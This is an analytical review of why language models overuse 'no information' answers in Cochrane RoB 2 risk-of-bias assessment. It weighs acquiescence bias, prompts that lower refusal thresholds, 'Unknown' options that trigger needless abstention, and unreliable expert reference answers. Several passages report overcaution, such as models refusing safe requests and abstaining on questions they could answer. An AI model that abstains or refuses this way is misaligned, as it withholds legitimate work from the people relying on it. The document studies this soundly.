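People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of what they believe, a habit called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on legal texts in English, German and Polish. He first had each model choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". He then asked either whether it agreed or whether it disagreed that the first label was right. He concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

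Braun's counts support a different conclusion. A consistent model that says "no" to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" should say "yes" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so its "no" answers to the two wordings should add up to 3,394 across the 3,394 English questions. The totals in the last column are sums of Braun's counts.

| Model | Chose the second label | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Total "no" |
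|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

Only GPT-4o exceeds 3,394, and only by 2%. The other four models said "yes" too often. To reach his conclusion, Braun compared how often the model answered "no" to the "disagree" question with how often it had chosen the second label, but "no" to that question corresponds to the first label.

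The counts show that the models rejected statements too readily. GPT-4o chose the second label over the first for 37% of the texts, but answered "no" to 58% of the questions about whether it agreed with the first. With both wordings of the question, all five models rejected the first label more often than when they chose between the two. This could be caution about endorsing a claim. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

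A lean towards rejecting statements would not shift all RoB 2 verdicts in the same direction, because "no" suggests a lower risk of bias on some signalling questions and a higher risk on others. The lean also did not carry over to the ROBOTO2 test. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were evaluated in both tests, and both answered "no" to RoB 2 questions less often than the experts did. They might have answered "no" more often without the "no information" option.

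Lack of knowledge can also make models lean towards "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted yes/no questions by whether a model had correct, incorrect or insufficient knowledge about them. They found that models tend to give a negative answer when their knowledge is insufficient, and that the prompt's format influenced the answers more than the meaning of "no" did.

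*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) separates three influences on newer models' answers. A model that answers "no" may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no" or favouring that option's position in the prompt. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, reversing the questions and the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang scored each tendency from −1 to +1, with negative values showing a tendency towards the word "no", the last option or a negative verdict.

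Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had the largest overall lean, at −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and position for −0.21. With neutral labels, it had no measurable preference for negative verdicts. Turning reasoning on reduced the overall lean by 0.70. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no overall lean (−0.08), but with neutral labels and its reasoning effort set to none, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 also favoured the affirmative verdict. If safety training had made these models reluctant to endorse things, they should have favoured negative verdicts.

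The order of the answer options could also affect RoB 2 judgements. The ROBOTO2 prompt listed "no information" last, and in Huang's yes/no questions every Claude model with a sizeable position effect favoured the last option. But the direction of the effect changed with other labels, and Huang's questions had only two options, so option order is only a possible contributor to the overuse of "no information".

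### Prompts can change the threshold for caution

A model can also become more cautious without further training. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each in vague and more explicit versions. They calculated discriminability (d′) and response bias (c) with the formulas used earlier for abstention, counting refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. A lower c means a model refuses more readily.

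All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusing (average c of 0.30) than under prompts that emphasised answering (0.55). The kind of prompt affected c much more than d′. After setting aside the variation explained by other factors, it explained 28.6% of the variation in c and 8.0% of the variation in d′ (partial eta squared).

More explicit prompts had a similar effect. Some ended with a rule for uncertain cases, such as refusing when unsure whether a request is safe. Average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for prompts with such a rule, while d′ barely changed (2.36 and 2.41). The models became more likely to refuse without becoming reliably better at recognising unsafe requests.

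If choosing NI works in the same way, instructions could make a rater more cautious without making it better at noticing missing information. The ROBOTO2 prompt told models to answer from the text supplied and stated when NI was correct. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, d′ was slightly lower when prompts told models to answer only if the evidence supported an answer (2.25) than when prompts told them to answer directly (2.46). Some of the caution in the ROBOTO2 test may therefore have come from the prompt.

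The prompt alone cannot explain why the four ROBOTO2 models behaved so differently, since they all received the same one. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, too, differences between models were far larger than differences between prompts, with a partial eta squared of 0.942 for c. Training could explain these differences, but so could any other difference between the models. The three proprietary models in the experiment, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered samples of only 28 to 30 requests, so their results are less certain.

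### GPT-3.5 as a counterexample

GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the safety-training hypothesis well, because it had clearly learned to refuse harmful requests but almost never chose "no information" (NI) in the ROBOTO2 test. When Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write safe replies to 2,000 harmful questions, most of its replies were refusals.

Chintalapati and colleagues wrote that safety mechanisms "might explain" GPT-3.5's "extreme bias" towards yes and no answers. Taken literally, this means safety mechanisms made GPT-4o abstain too much and GPT-3.5 too little. If they can have either effect, we can't use them to predict which one a given model will show. The researchers may instead have meant that GPT-3.5 lacked mechanisms that later models acquired, but they did not say so.

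The second reading is the best defence of the hypothesis. Developers may have taught GPT-3.5 mainly to refuse dangerous requests, and taught later models to withhold claims they could not support as well. Refusals can change between versions of a model. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model's refusals separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions but was no better at detecting the dangerous ones. We cannot infer from this what changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Chintalapati and colleagues gave no evidence about how the training of their four models differed.

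GPT-4o abstained far more than GPT-3.5, but it was also better at recognising missing information. The extra abstentions could come from new safety methods, a greater ability to notice what a report leaves out, or both.

Among the three later models, GPT-4o overused NI far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which overused it more than Llama 3.3 70B. Readiness to refuse does not obviously explain this order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose NI less often than GPT-4o, even though it refused 73% of questions about controlled substances in an earlier test that Weidener and colleagues cite. That test did not include GPT-4o, so it is unclear which of the two refuses more readily.

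Researchers could test this directly with Bianchi and colleagues' method, by adding different numbers of safety examples to the same model's training and then giving each version the same signalling questions. To test whether the medical subject matters, they could also rewrite trial reports as experiments on something harmless, such as fertiliser, leaving out the same details. If models choose NI because medical questions resemble dangerous ones, they should choose it less often for the fertiliser reports.

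## The case that offering an "unknown" option creates the abstention

A model can answer "no information" (NI) only if the prompt lists NI as a permitted answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that adding an option such as "Unknown" can cause models to abstain even on questions they can answer.

The October 2026 version of their paper reports ten experiments, most of them on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Ling and colleagues warn that the models, which ran on a partner company's own servers, performed very differently from the public versions. The exact figures may therefore not apply to the public versions.

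### Adding "Unknown" to true/false questions

The main experiment used 1,000 logic questions, each with a set of facts and a conclusion that was either true or false. Half came from FLD, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, and half from FOLIO, whose questions people wrote in ordinary language. Ling and colleagues asked each question once with only "True" and "False" as answers and once with a third answer, "Unknown" ("Uncertain" for FOLIO).

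| Model and questions | Correct without the option | Correct with the option | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

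On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions. They chose "Unknown" much more often, 85.1% of the time, on 600 further questions for which it was the correct answer. By the formulas used earlier, these rates give a discriminability (d′) of about 1.44 and a response bias (c) of −0.32, which indicates a tendency to abstain.

The same change had almost no effect on 2,000 four-option exam questions. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any question set. The models abstained on 0.6% to 2.5% of medical licensing questions, so medical subject matter alone did not make them abstain often.

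The contrast is more likely to come from what the prompts implied about the extra answer than from the answer format. When Ling and colleagues relabelled the logic answers as A, B and C, abstention changed by at most 6.3 points, too little to explain the contrast. With "Unknown" available, the choices in the FLD prompt were "true, false, or undetermined". In logic, "undetermined" is a proper verdict on a conclusion that the facts neither prove nor disprove. The exam prompt still included the instruction to select one of the given options, and nothing in it suggested that "Unknown" might be correct.

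Adding "Unknown" as a third answer also made the logic questions harder. When the only choices are "True" and "False", a model that finds no proof can choose "False" and will often be right. Once "Unknown" is an option, the model must find a disproof before it can choose "False" instead.

### Two questions with and without the option

One FLD puzzle asks whether "Kendra is presidential" is true. The sentences are nonsense, so only the logic can help. The proof has five steps:

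1. The eccentric "waxes animalism" and does not "still Manzoni".
2. If so, the eccentric is an adventure.
3. Anyone who is an adventure "entrenches meningoencephalitis".
4. If the eccentric does that, the greenbottle is a thirstiness.
5. If the greenbottle is a thirstiness, Kendra is presidential.

Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano went through all five steps and answered "True". When given the option, it found the rule in step 5, noted that no fact states that the greenbottle is a thirstiness, and answered "Unknown" without checking whether the other facts imply this. When Ling and colleagues asked again without the option, the model reached "True" by a different chain of facts. The option seems to have made the model stop searching too early.

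One FOLIO question supports Ling and colleagues' argument less well. It asks, among other things, whether Jack is an iPhone. The facts imply that Jack is human, and they state that he is either a human or a phone. If he can't be both, he isn't an iPhone, and the correct answer is "False". When "Uncertain" was an option, GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack need not be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues treat this reasoning as having already reached "False". But it shows only that the facts don't prove the conclusion, which is also true of undetermined conclusions, so "Uncertain" fitted the model's incomplete reasoning.

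### Replacing "Unknown" with a random word

Ling and colleagues next changed the wording of the third answer. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" hardly changed the abstention rate. Even "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which have nothing to do with uncertainty, changed it by no more than 6.2 points. One model's output included the explanation that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

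Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option causes the abstention whatever it is called. But the models were still told to judge whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, and "Cerulean" was the only answer left for "undetermined". The result shows that models can work out the meaning of an odd label from its context. To show that any extra option causes abstention, they would also have had to remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

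Moving "Unknown" to first, second or third place also made little difference, changing abstention by at most 4.1 points. This makes it less likely that listing NI last in the prompt caused models to overuse it in the ROBOTO2 test.

### Asking again without the option

The most important experiment tested whether the models could answer the questions they had abstained on. Ling and colleagues continued each conversation by telling the model it had to choose "True" or "False". The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

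This means that some of the abstentions were unnecessary, but many reflected real difficulty. Suppose a model knows the answers to some of these questions and guesses the rest, getting half of its guesses right. To reach 66% accuracy on 100 questions, it would have to know 32 answers and guess the other 68, getting 34 right. Under this simple assumption, about two-thirds of the abstentions were on questions the model could not answer.

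Accuracy on the reruns also varied, from 52.5% to 83.4% depending on the model and question set. GPT-5.4-nano on FLD had both the lowest accuracy and the highest abstention rate, 69.4%. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so the reruns give little evidence that it could have answered the questions it abstained on.

The 32% may be too high because the follow-up message, besides removing the option, told the model to pay more attention and said that the question "can be reasoned out", which implied that "Unknown" was wrong. The model also got a second attempt.

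The main experiment gives a rough check without these problems. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points while models abstained on 34.5% of questions. If the option did not affect accuracy on the questions they still answered, the models had originally answered about 57% (19.8 ÷ 34.5) of the abstained questions correctly. The same formula then gives about 15% as the share of known answers.

Abstention also became more common as the puzzles required more steps, as would be expected if difficulty contributed. But it sometimes exceeded 20% even for puzzles of one to three steps, so difficulty was not the only cause.

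### Explanations, reasoning and repeated runs

Ling and colleagues also asked the models why they had abstained, offering two reasons: the question was too difficult and they had given up, or there wasn't enough information to answer it. The models chose the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question was answerable. But a model that has searched for a proof and missed it can't easily tell that one exists. The same problem could affect risk-of-bias work, where a model that overlooks a sentence may report that the trial paper lacks the information.

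In another experiment, Ling and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether the reasoning that models wrote before answering supported or contradicted the conclusion. This judge failed to recover the correct answer from 34.4% of the reasoning written without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% of the reasoning written with it. The models' own accuracy fell much more when the option was offered, from 79.4% to 59.5%. Ling and colleagues infer that models often reach the correct answer in their reasoning but then answer "Unknown".

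The evidence is weaker for the questions on which models abstained, where 40.6% of the reasoning pointed to the correct answer and 37.4% to the opposite one. A difference this small could easily arise by chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the reasoning alone does not establish that a correct answer survived, and they rely on the reruns for that claim.

When the researchers asked each of these questions three times with the option available, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them, compared with about 8% expected if the abstentions were independent. This consistency rules out random noise but not real difficulty, since a question that is too hard for a model once will usually be too hard again. Other experiments in the paper link the effect to instruction tuning and to smaller models.

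### Naming "I abstain" as a permitted reply

A single line in the prompt can have an even larger effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of post-training, on 500 short factual questions. Some prompts included a scoring rule with a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a model scored 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

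| Added to the question | Mean abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", no scoring rule | 55% |
| A line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", no scoring rule | 54% |
| Scoring rule at 75% | 20% |
| Scoring rule at 75% and a request to keep the reply short | 9% |
| Scoring rule at 75% and the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Adding the "I abstain" line to the scoring rule raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have increased abstention, but with the line in place, it fell by 0.8 points. The models responded much more to being offered the option to abstain than to the stated conditions for using it.

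Abstention was already at 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to increase. But abstention also increased little, by at most 3.4 points, in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the "I abstain" line. That line both named a reply and restricted the format. Moon could not fully separate these effects, but asking for short replies lowered abstention and giving permission to abstain raised it, which suggests that naming the reply mattered more.

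Many of the abstentions were probably sensible, because the 12 versions answered only 35% to 61% of questions correctly when told never to abstain. Moon's models were also small (3 to 32 billion parameters), and he cites an earlier test in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose.

Commercial models can also abstain much more when given permission. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions with and without an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. With the instruction, the share of questions answered fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini and from nearly all to 70% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of questions when given the instruction.

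Zong and colleagues then asked for a best guess on each question where a model had abstained. GPT-5 mini had abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right. The abstention instruction made it far more cautious, though it did not abstain at random.

### Evidence that abstention follows confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a model's confidence in its answer predicts when it abstains, so abstention does not depend only on the list of answers. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They adjusted these probabilities to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions.

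They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It abstained less often when it had been more confident at first, and confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or the other measures they tested.

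GPT-4o's confidence guided whether it abstained, but it was also very cautious. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, so it often withheld answers that had roughly a three-in-four chance of being right. It answered 63.7% of all the questions correctly without the "unknown" option and 30.0% with it. If the option did not change its answers to the questions it still answered, it would have been right on about 60% of those on which it abstained.

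To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal activity they could access. They took the difference between its activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was less confident, and treated this as the direction of higher confidence. On 500 other questions, they shifted the activity along this direction, towards or away from confidence, while the model processed the prompt. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

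This is good evidence that changing the model's internal state changes whether it abstains. But the researchers may have changed more than confidence. They defined confident cases by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so their direction may partly represent a tendency to choose the abstention option.

### Why both can be true

Confidence can determine which questions a model is most likely to abstain on, while the prompt determines how confident it must be before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues describe the decision with a formula of this kind, where C is the model's confidence, T its cut-off and s a measure of how gradual the change is around the cut-off:

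Probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/s))

For GPT-4o, T was about 77 and s about 20. The last column of this table shows what would happen if a different prompt lowered the cut-off to 37, an invented figure:

| Confidence | Abstains with a cut-off of 77 | Abstains with a cut-off of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 73% | 27% |
| 77% | 50% | 12% |
| 97% | 27% | 5% |

In both columns, the model abstains most often where it is least confident, but lowering the cut-off removes most of the abstentions. Changing the cut-off changes response bias, while discriminability depends on how well confidence separates the questions. Without the "unknown" option there is no cut-off, so the model has to answer every question, even when it can only guess.

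This also explains why GPT-4o often abstained on four-option questions in Kumaran and colleagues' test, while the models in Ling and colleagues' test rarely did. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt gave GPT-4o a reason to treat abstaining as an answer that might be correct.

The cut-off for abstaining depends on the model as well as the prompt. Given the same warning, the four models in Kumaran and colleagues' main analysis abstained on 27% to 82% of questions. Llama 3.1 70B was left out of that analysis because it abstained on only 4%. Unlike Moon's small models, GPT-4o also responded to stated thresholds, but it remained too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only about 46%.

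### Yes/no questions about risk of bias

RoB 2 signalling questions are yes/no questions with NI added, so they resemble the logic questions more than the exam questions. The ROBOTO2 prompt also indicated that NI might be correct by explaining when to choose it. For question 1.1, Chintalapati and colleagues wrote separate instructions for "yes", "no" and NI, but covered "probably yes" and "probably no" together in a final paragraph about judgements that an assessor may make "in some situations". Models may have treated NI as a standard answer and the "probably" answers as exceptions.

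The abstention rates are compatible with this account. On questions the experts had answered, the three later models abstained 26% to 41% of the time, compared with an average of 34.5% on the answerable logic questions. But GPT-3.5 was given the same answer options and almost never chose NI, so offering NI is not enough to make every model overuse it.

No published study appears to have asked the same models the same signalling questions with and without a "no information" option. The closest evidence comes from tools that never offer one. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Lai, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which ChatGPT and Claude assessed 30 trials twice each, using a modified Cochrane tool with four answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". The tool's designers deliberately left out "unclear".

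The models made 38 errors in 120 assessments of whether the allocation sequence was random. In 30 of these errors, they correctly noted that the report gave no details but chose the more reassuring answer, "probably yes". They had no NI option, and the prompt told them to answer "probably no" when details were missing. The researchers suggest that the word "random" in the reports encouraged the "probably yes" answers. These were 2023 models, and newer ones might behave differently.

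In one small test, newer models given no "unknown" option were not consistently harsher or more lenient than human reviewers. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with human reviewers on nine trials, using the four-answer tool ROBUST-RCT. Only DeepSeek-R1's judgements differed significantly from the reviewers' in overall severity. Those of GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B did not, but with 54 judgements per model the study could have missed a modest difference.

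A direct test would remove NI from the ROBOTO2 prompt and score the forced answers on questions where a model wrongly abstained. Accuracy above 50% would not show that the model knew the answers. The experts answered "no" to 67% of the questions where GPT-4o wrongly abstained, so a model that always said "no" would score slightly higher than the 66% in Ling and colleagues' reruns.

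## The case that the models lacked the evidence or the reference answers were unreliable

A model may correctly answer "no information" (NI) based on the text it received and still be marked wrong, because the expert who supplied the reference answer had the whole paper. The expert may also have been wrong, or may have chosen between NI and "probably" differently than an equally qualified colleague would. In these cases, part of the excess NI answers in the ROBOTO2 test would come from the test itself rather than from any tendency of the models.

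### How much of the paper the models saw

In three of the five settings, the models saw only the few paragraphs a search program picked. Chintalapati and colleagues checked the program on questions for which a rater had recorded a supporting passage. The program ranked that passage first 26.8% of the time, in the top three 45.5% of the time, and in the top ten 67.8% of the time.

Suppose the search returns only a sentence calling the trial randomised, but the next page of the paper describes a computer-generated list. A model that follows the prompt's instruction to answer from the supplied text should answer NI to question 1.1, but the test will count that answer as an error.

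One of the paper's examples shows how uneven the search results could be. The question was whether carers in a trial of a nasal spray for children with asthma knew which treatment each child received. The first paragraph retrieved described an identical placebo and concealed allocation, which is what an assessor needs. The other two were about asthma symptom scores.

The 45.5% figure probably overstates the problem, because the raters recorded at most one passage per question and a paper may contain the same information in several places. In the part of their test that used experts' quotations, Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash often reached the expert's judgement from somewhat different text. Of all its answers, 46% were correct but used text that did not very closely match the expert's quotation. That share fell to 3% when slight overlap counted as a match.

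More text helped in some domains much more than in others, as these F1 scores with one paragraph and then with the full paper show:

| Domain | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 0.83 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.82 | 0.68 → 0.84 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.80 |
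| Measurement of the outcome | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.87 → 0.88 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.75 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
| All questions | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.60 → 0.71 |

The scores rose most for deviations and missing data, where an assessor often has to combine facts from different parts of a paper. They did not improve for selection of the reported result, where the decisive documents are often outside the paper. This pattern would occur if the models lacked the evidence they needed.

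However, a higher F1 score does not show which errors went away. Chintalapati and colleagues wrote that more context "somewhat" reduced the models' caution, but their published counts of each answer average over all the settings, so they don't show how much the models still overused NI when they had the full paper. The released data and code could be used to count the answers separately for each setting.

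Even the full-paper setting may have omitted evidence. The software converted each PDF into a list of paragraphs, section headings and details such as the title and abstract. If a report gave the number of dropouts only in a flow diagram or table, the models may not have received it.

The sentences that experts quote are not always enough either. When Huang and colleagues gave one model only those sentences, it judged correctly 61.4% of the time, 2.8 percentage points less than with retrieved text. They suggest that isolated sentences can lack context that the judgement requires, but they ran this comparison once, so the difference may be noise.

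### Calculating missing data for question 3.1

Question 3.1 asks whether outcome data were available for all or nearly all participants. Few papers answer this in words, so the assessor has to work it out. Take an invented trial that randomised 120 people and analysed 111:

1. Find the number of people randomised, which may be in the abstract, the methods or a flow diagram. Here it is 120.
2. Find the number with data for this outcome at this point in time, which may be in a results table. Here it is 111.
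3. Divide the second number by the first: 111 ÷ 120 = 92.5%, with nine people missing.
4. Decide whether 92.5% is "nearly all".

The last step depends on the type of outcome. For a continuous outcome, such as a pain score, Higgins and colleagues advise that data from 95% of participants is often enough. That would be 114 people in this trial, so an assessor would probably answer "no" or "probably no".

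For a yes/no outcome, such as death, they compare the number of people whose outcomes are missing with the number of events. If nine outcomes are missing and 60 people died, the missing outcomes could change the result only a little, so "probably yes" is reasonable. If only three died, the missing nine could include more deaths than the researchers recorded, so "no" is the better answer.

NI is correct only if the report gives no information about the extent of missing data, so a model with the full paper has no reason to choose NI here. But a model with only one paragraph may have the 120 and not the 111, in which case it can't do the division.

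The figures can also be misleading when researchers fill in missing values with estimates and report an analysis of all 120 people. Higgins and colleagues count the estimated values as missing, so a model that only compared the two totals would wrongly answer "yes".

Experts can disagree even when they have the same numbers. In the *RoBuster* study, two experts marked the same passage of a trial report, which said that researchers had assessed 69 of the 71 people in one group and 64 of the 67 in the other after eight weeks. Overall, that is 96.4%. One expert answered "yes" and the other "no". *RoBuster* then set a threshold of 95%, which makes the answer "yes".

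Older models also had trouble with tables. GPT-3.5 matched the expert on three of ten trials for question 1.3, which concerns differences between the groups at the start of a trial. It often relied on the text of a paper when the important data were in a table. The *RoBuster* researchers suspected that the software had mixed up rows and columns.

The evidence on newer models is less specific. Lai and colleagues gave o3-mini-high the full text of each trial. It disagreed with the Cochrane authors 74 times, and 19 of those disagreements arose because the model and the Cochrane authors had extracted different facts. The researchers did not count how many of the 19 involved tables or arithmetic. They were also unsure how ChatGPT's web interface processed the PDFs, so some information may have been lost before it reached the model.

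### Looking for an analysis plan for question 5.1

Question 5.1 is whether the researchers followed an analysis plan that they had made before seeing unblinded outcome data. To answer it properly, an assessor needs the plan, which may be in a trial registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, a published protocol or a separate statistical document. The assessor checks the plan's date, then compares the planned measurements and analyses with those in the paper.

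A trial report may give a registration number, but reviewers can't tell from the number alone what the researchers planned. Higgins and colleagues strongly encourage reviewers to find the plan, and to ask the trial's researchers for it if it isn't public. Sometimes even the registry entry is too vague, for example when it lists pain as an outcome without naming the scale or the time of measurement.

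For questions 5.2 and 5.3, which ask whether the researchers picked a result from several measurements or analyses, the guidance prescribes NI when the assessor has no sufficiently detailed plan and there was more than one way to measure or analyse the outcome. A model with only the paper will often be in this position. Its NI would then be correct for the text it has, but would be marked wrong against the answer of an expert who has checked the registry.

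It is unclear how often this happened in the ROBOTO2 test. The raters recorded a supporting passage for only 11 of their 750 answers about selection of the reported result, compared with 197 of 750 about randomisation. They may have relied on other documents, or the paper may have contained nothing to quote. With only 11 answers, each one is 9% of the sample, so the models' scores with the raters' passages in this domain (0.45 to 0.59) are almost meaningless.

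Missing documents can't explain the differences between models, because Claude scored far higher than Llama in this domain when both received the same full paper.

Experts can disagree even when they have access to the registry. The two *RoBuster* experts used the registry entry as well as the paper when a trial had one, but they gave the same answer to question 5.1 on only two of nine trials.

### What experts add from their own knowledge

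Experts can often answer "probably yes" or "probably no" because they know how people in their field run trials. In the test by Lai and colleagues, such knowledge probably helped the human reviewers infer low risk from the phrase "centralized randomization". In such a system, a central office or computer typically reveals each assignment only after a patient has enrolled, so the staff recruiting patients can't see the next assignment.

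On randomisation, 15 of o3-mini-high's 22 disagreements with the Cochrane authors were about how to judge facts that both had found. The same was true of 12 of the 18 disagreements on selection of the reported result. Retrieving more text would not have resolved them.

Other questions require knowledge of the patients. *RoBuster* gives the example of a trial that counts falls, where an assessor answering question 3.3 has to consider whether people missed their follow-up appointment because they had fallen.

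The ROBOTO2 prompt made such inferences difficult. To apply Cochrane's exception for an experienced trials unit writing under a word limit, a model needs information about who ran the trial and where they published it. Paragraphs chosen for their similarity to a question about random sequences will rarely contain either fact, and the instruction to use the given passage may make a model less likely to use information from its training.

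### How often human raters agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two raters agree on 70% of questions and would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Chintalapati and colleagues reported the same value for two raters who independently assessed 20 trials (440 signalling questions). One rater leaned towards "some concerns" or "high risk", while the other more often chose "low risk" when the information seemed sufficient. They reached full agreement after meeting to discuss their answers and reread the guidance.

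The two raters used the ROBOTO2 tool, which showed them answers suggested by GPT-3.5. The suggestions may have made their answers more similar, so the agreement score of 0.40 may not apply to the 245 manual assessments that supplied the reference answers. GPT-3.5 also almost never suggested NI, which could have made both raters less likely to choose it.

Other experts have agreed even less. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters assess 70 trials. Kappa was 0.16 for the overall judgement. By domain, it was 0.45 for the randomisation process, 0.30 for selection of the reported result, 0.22 for missing outcome data and only 0.04 for deviations from the intended interventions in trials assessed for the effect of assignment. The 0.45 applies to randomisation alone, although Chintalapati and colleagues cite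 it as typical agreement at the domain level.

The raters said one of their main difficulties was knowing too little about the trials' subject matter. They also had no practice round, as Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues explain in *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, a preliminary report on the first 30 trials.

Shared instructions can greatly improve agreement between raters. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) studied four raters working on a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, kappa for the overall judgement was −0.15, slightly worse than chance. The raters then wrote instructions for answering the signalling questions in that review. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and reached 0.42 on the remaining eleven.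 Practising and writing the instructions took about 40 hours.

The right answer to a signalling question depends partly on conventions that a team develops for its own review. A model given only the general guidance may apply it reasonably and still disagree with the team.

Published judgements can also contain mistakes. Lai and colleagues found what they believed was a typographical error affecting three domains of one trial in a Cochrane review. Correcting it raised o3-mini-high's accuracy on deviations from 69.0% to 72.4% in the first run, but lowered it from 82.8% to 79.3% in the second, because the model's original answer had matched the error.

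Unreliable reference answers would lower a model's measured accuracy, but they would not necessarily make it seem to overuse NI. In the averaged ROBOTO2 counts for GPT-4o, the experts chose NI on 26% of questions. If some of their answers were random picks from "yes", "no" and NI, a third of those picks would be NI. This would push the experts' NI share up towards 33% and make GPT-4o's excess look smaller than it was. Expert errors could explain the excess only if the experts missed NI more often than they wrongly chose it.

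The *RoBuster* results show that experts differ over when to choose NI. In 83% of the disagreements between its two experts, one gave an answer and the other had NI. That share may be inflated, because the study recorded NI whenever an expert had marked no text for a question.

If the ROBOTO2 raters were unusually willing to infer answers, all the models would have looked more cautious than they were. That would not explain why GPT-4o abstained so much more than GPT-3.5, since the same group of experts supplied the reference answers for both.

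### "Not enough information" in fact-checking

Automated fact-checkers face a similar choice when they decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Researchers can control what evidence a model receives, so they can test directly whether missing evidence causes abstention.

The results of *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) suggest that models may respond to failed searches by answering "not enough information". The paper treats the evidence as sufficient if the search found the summary of the matching fact-check article.

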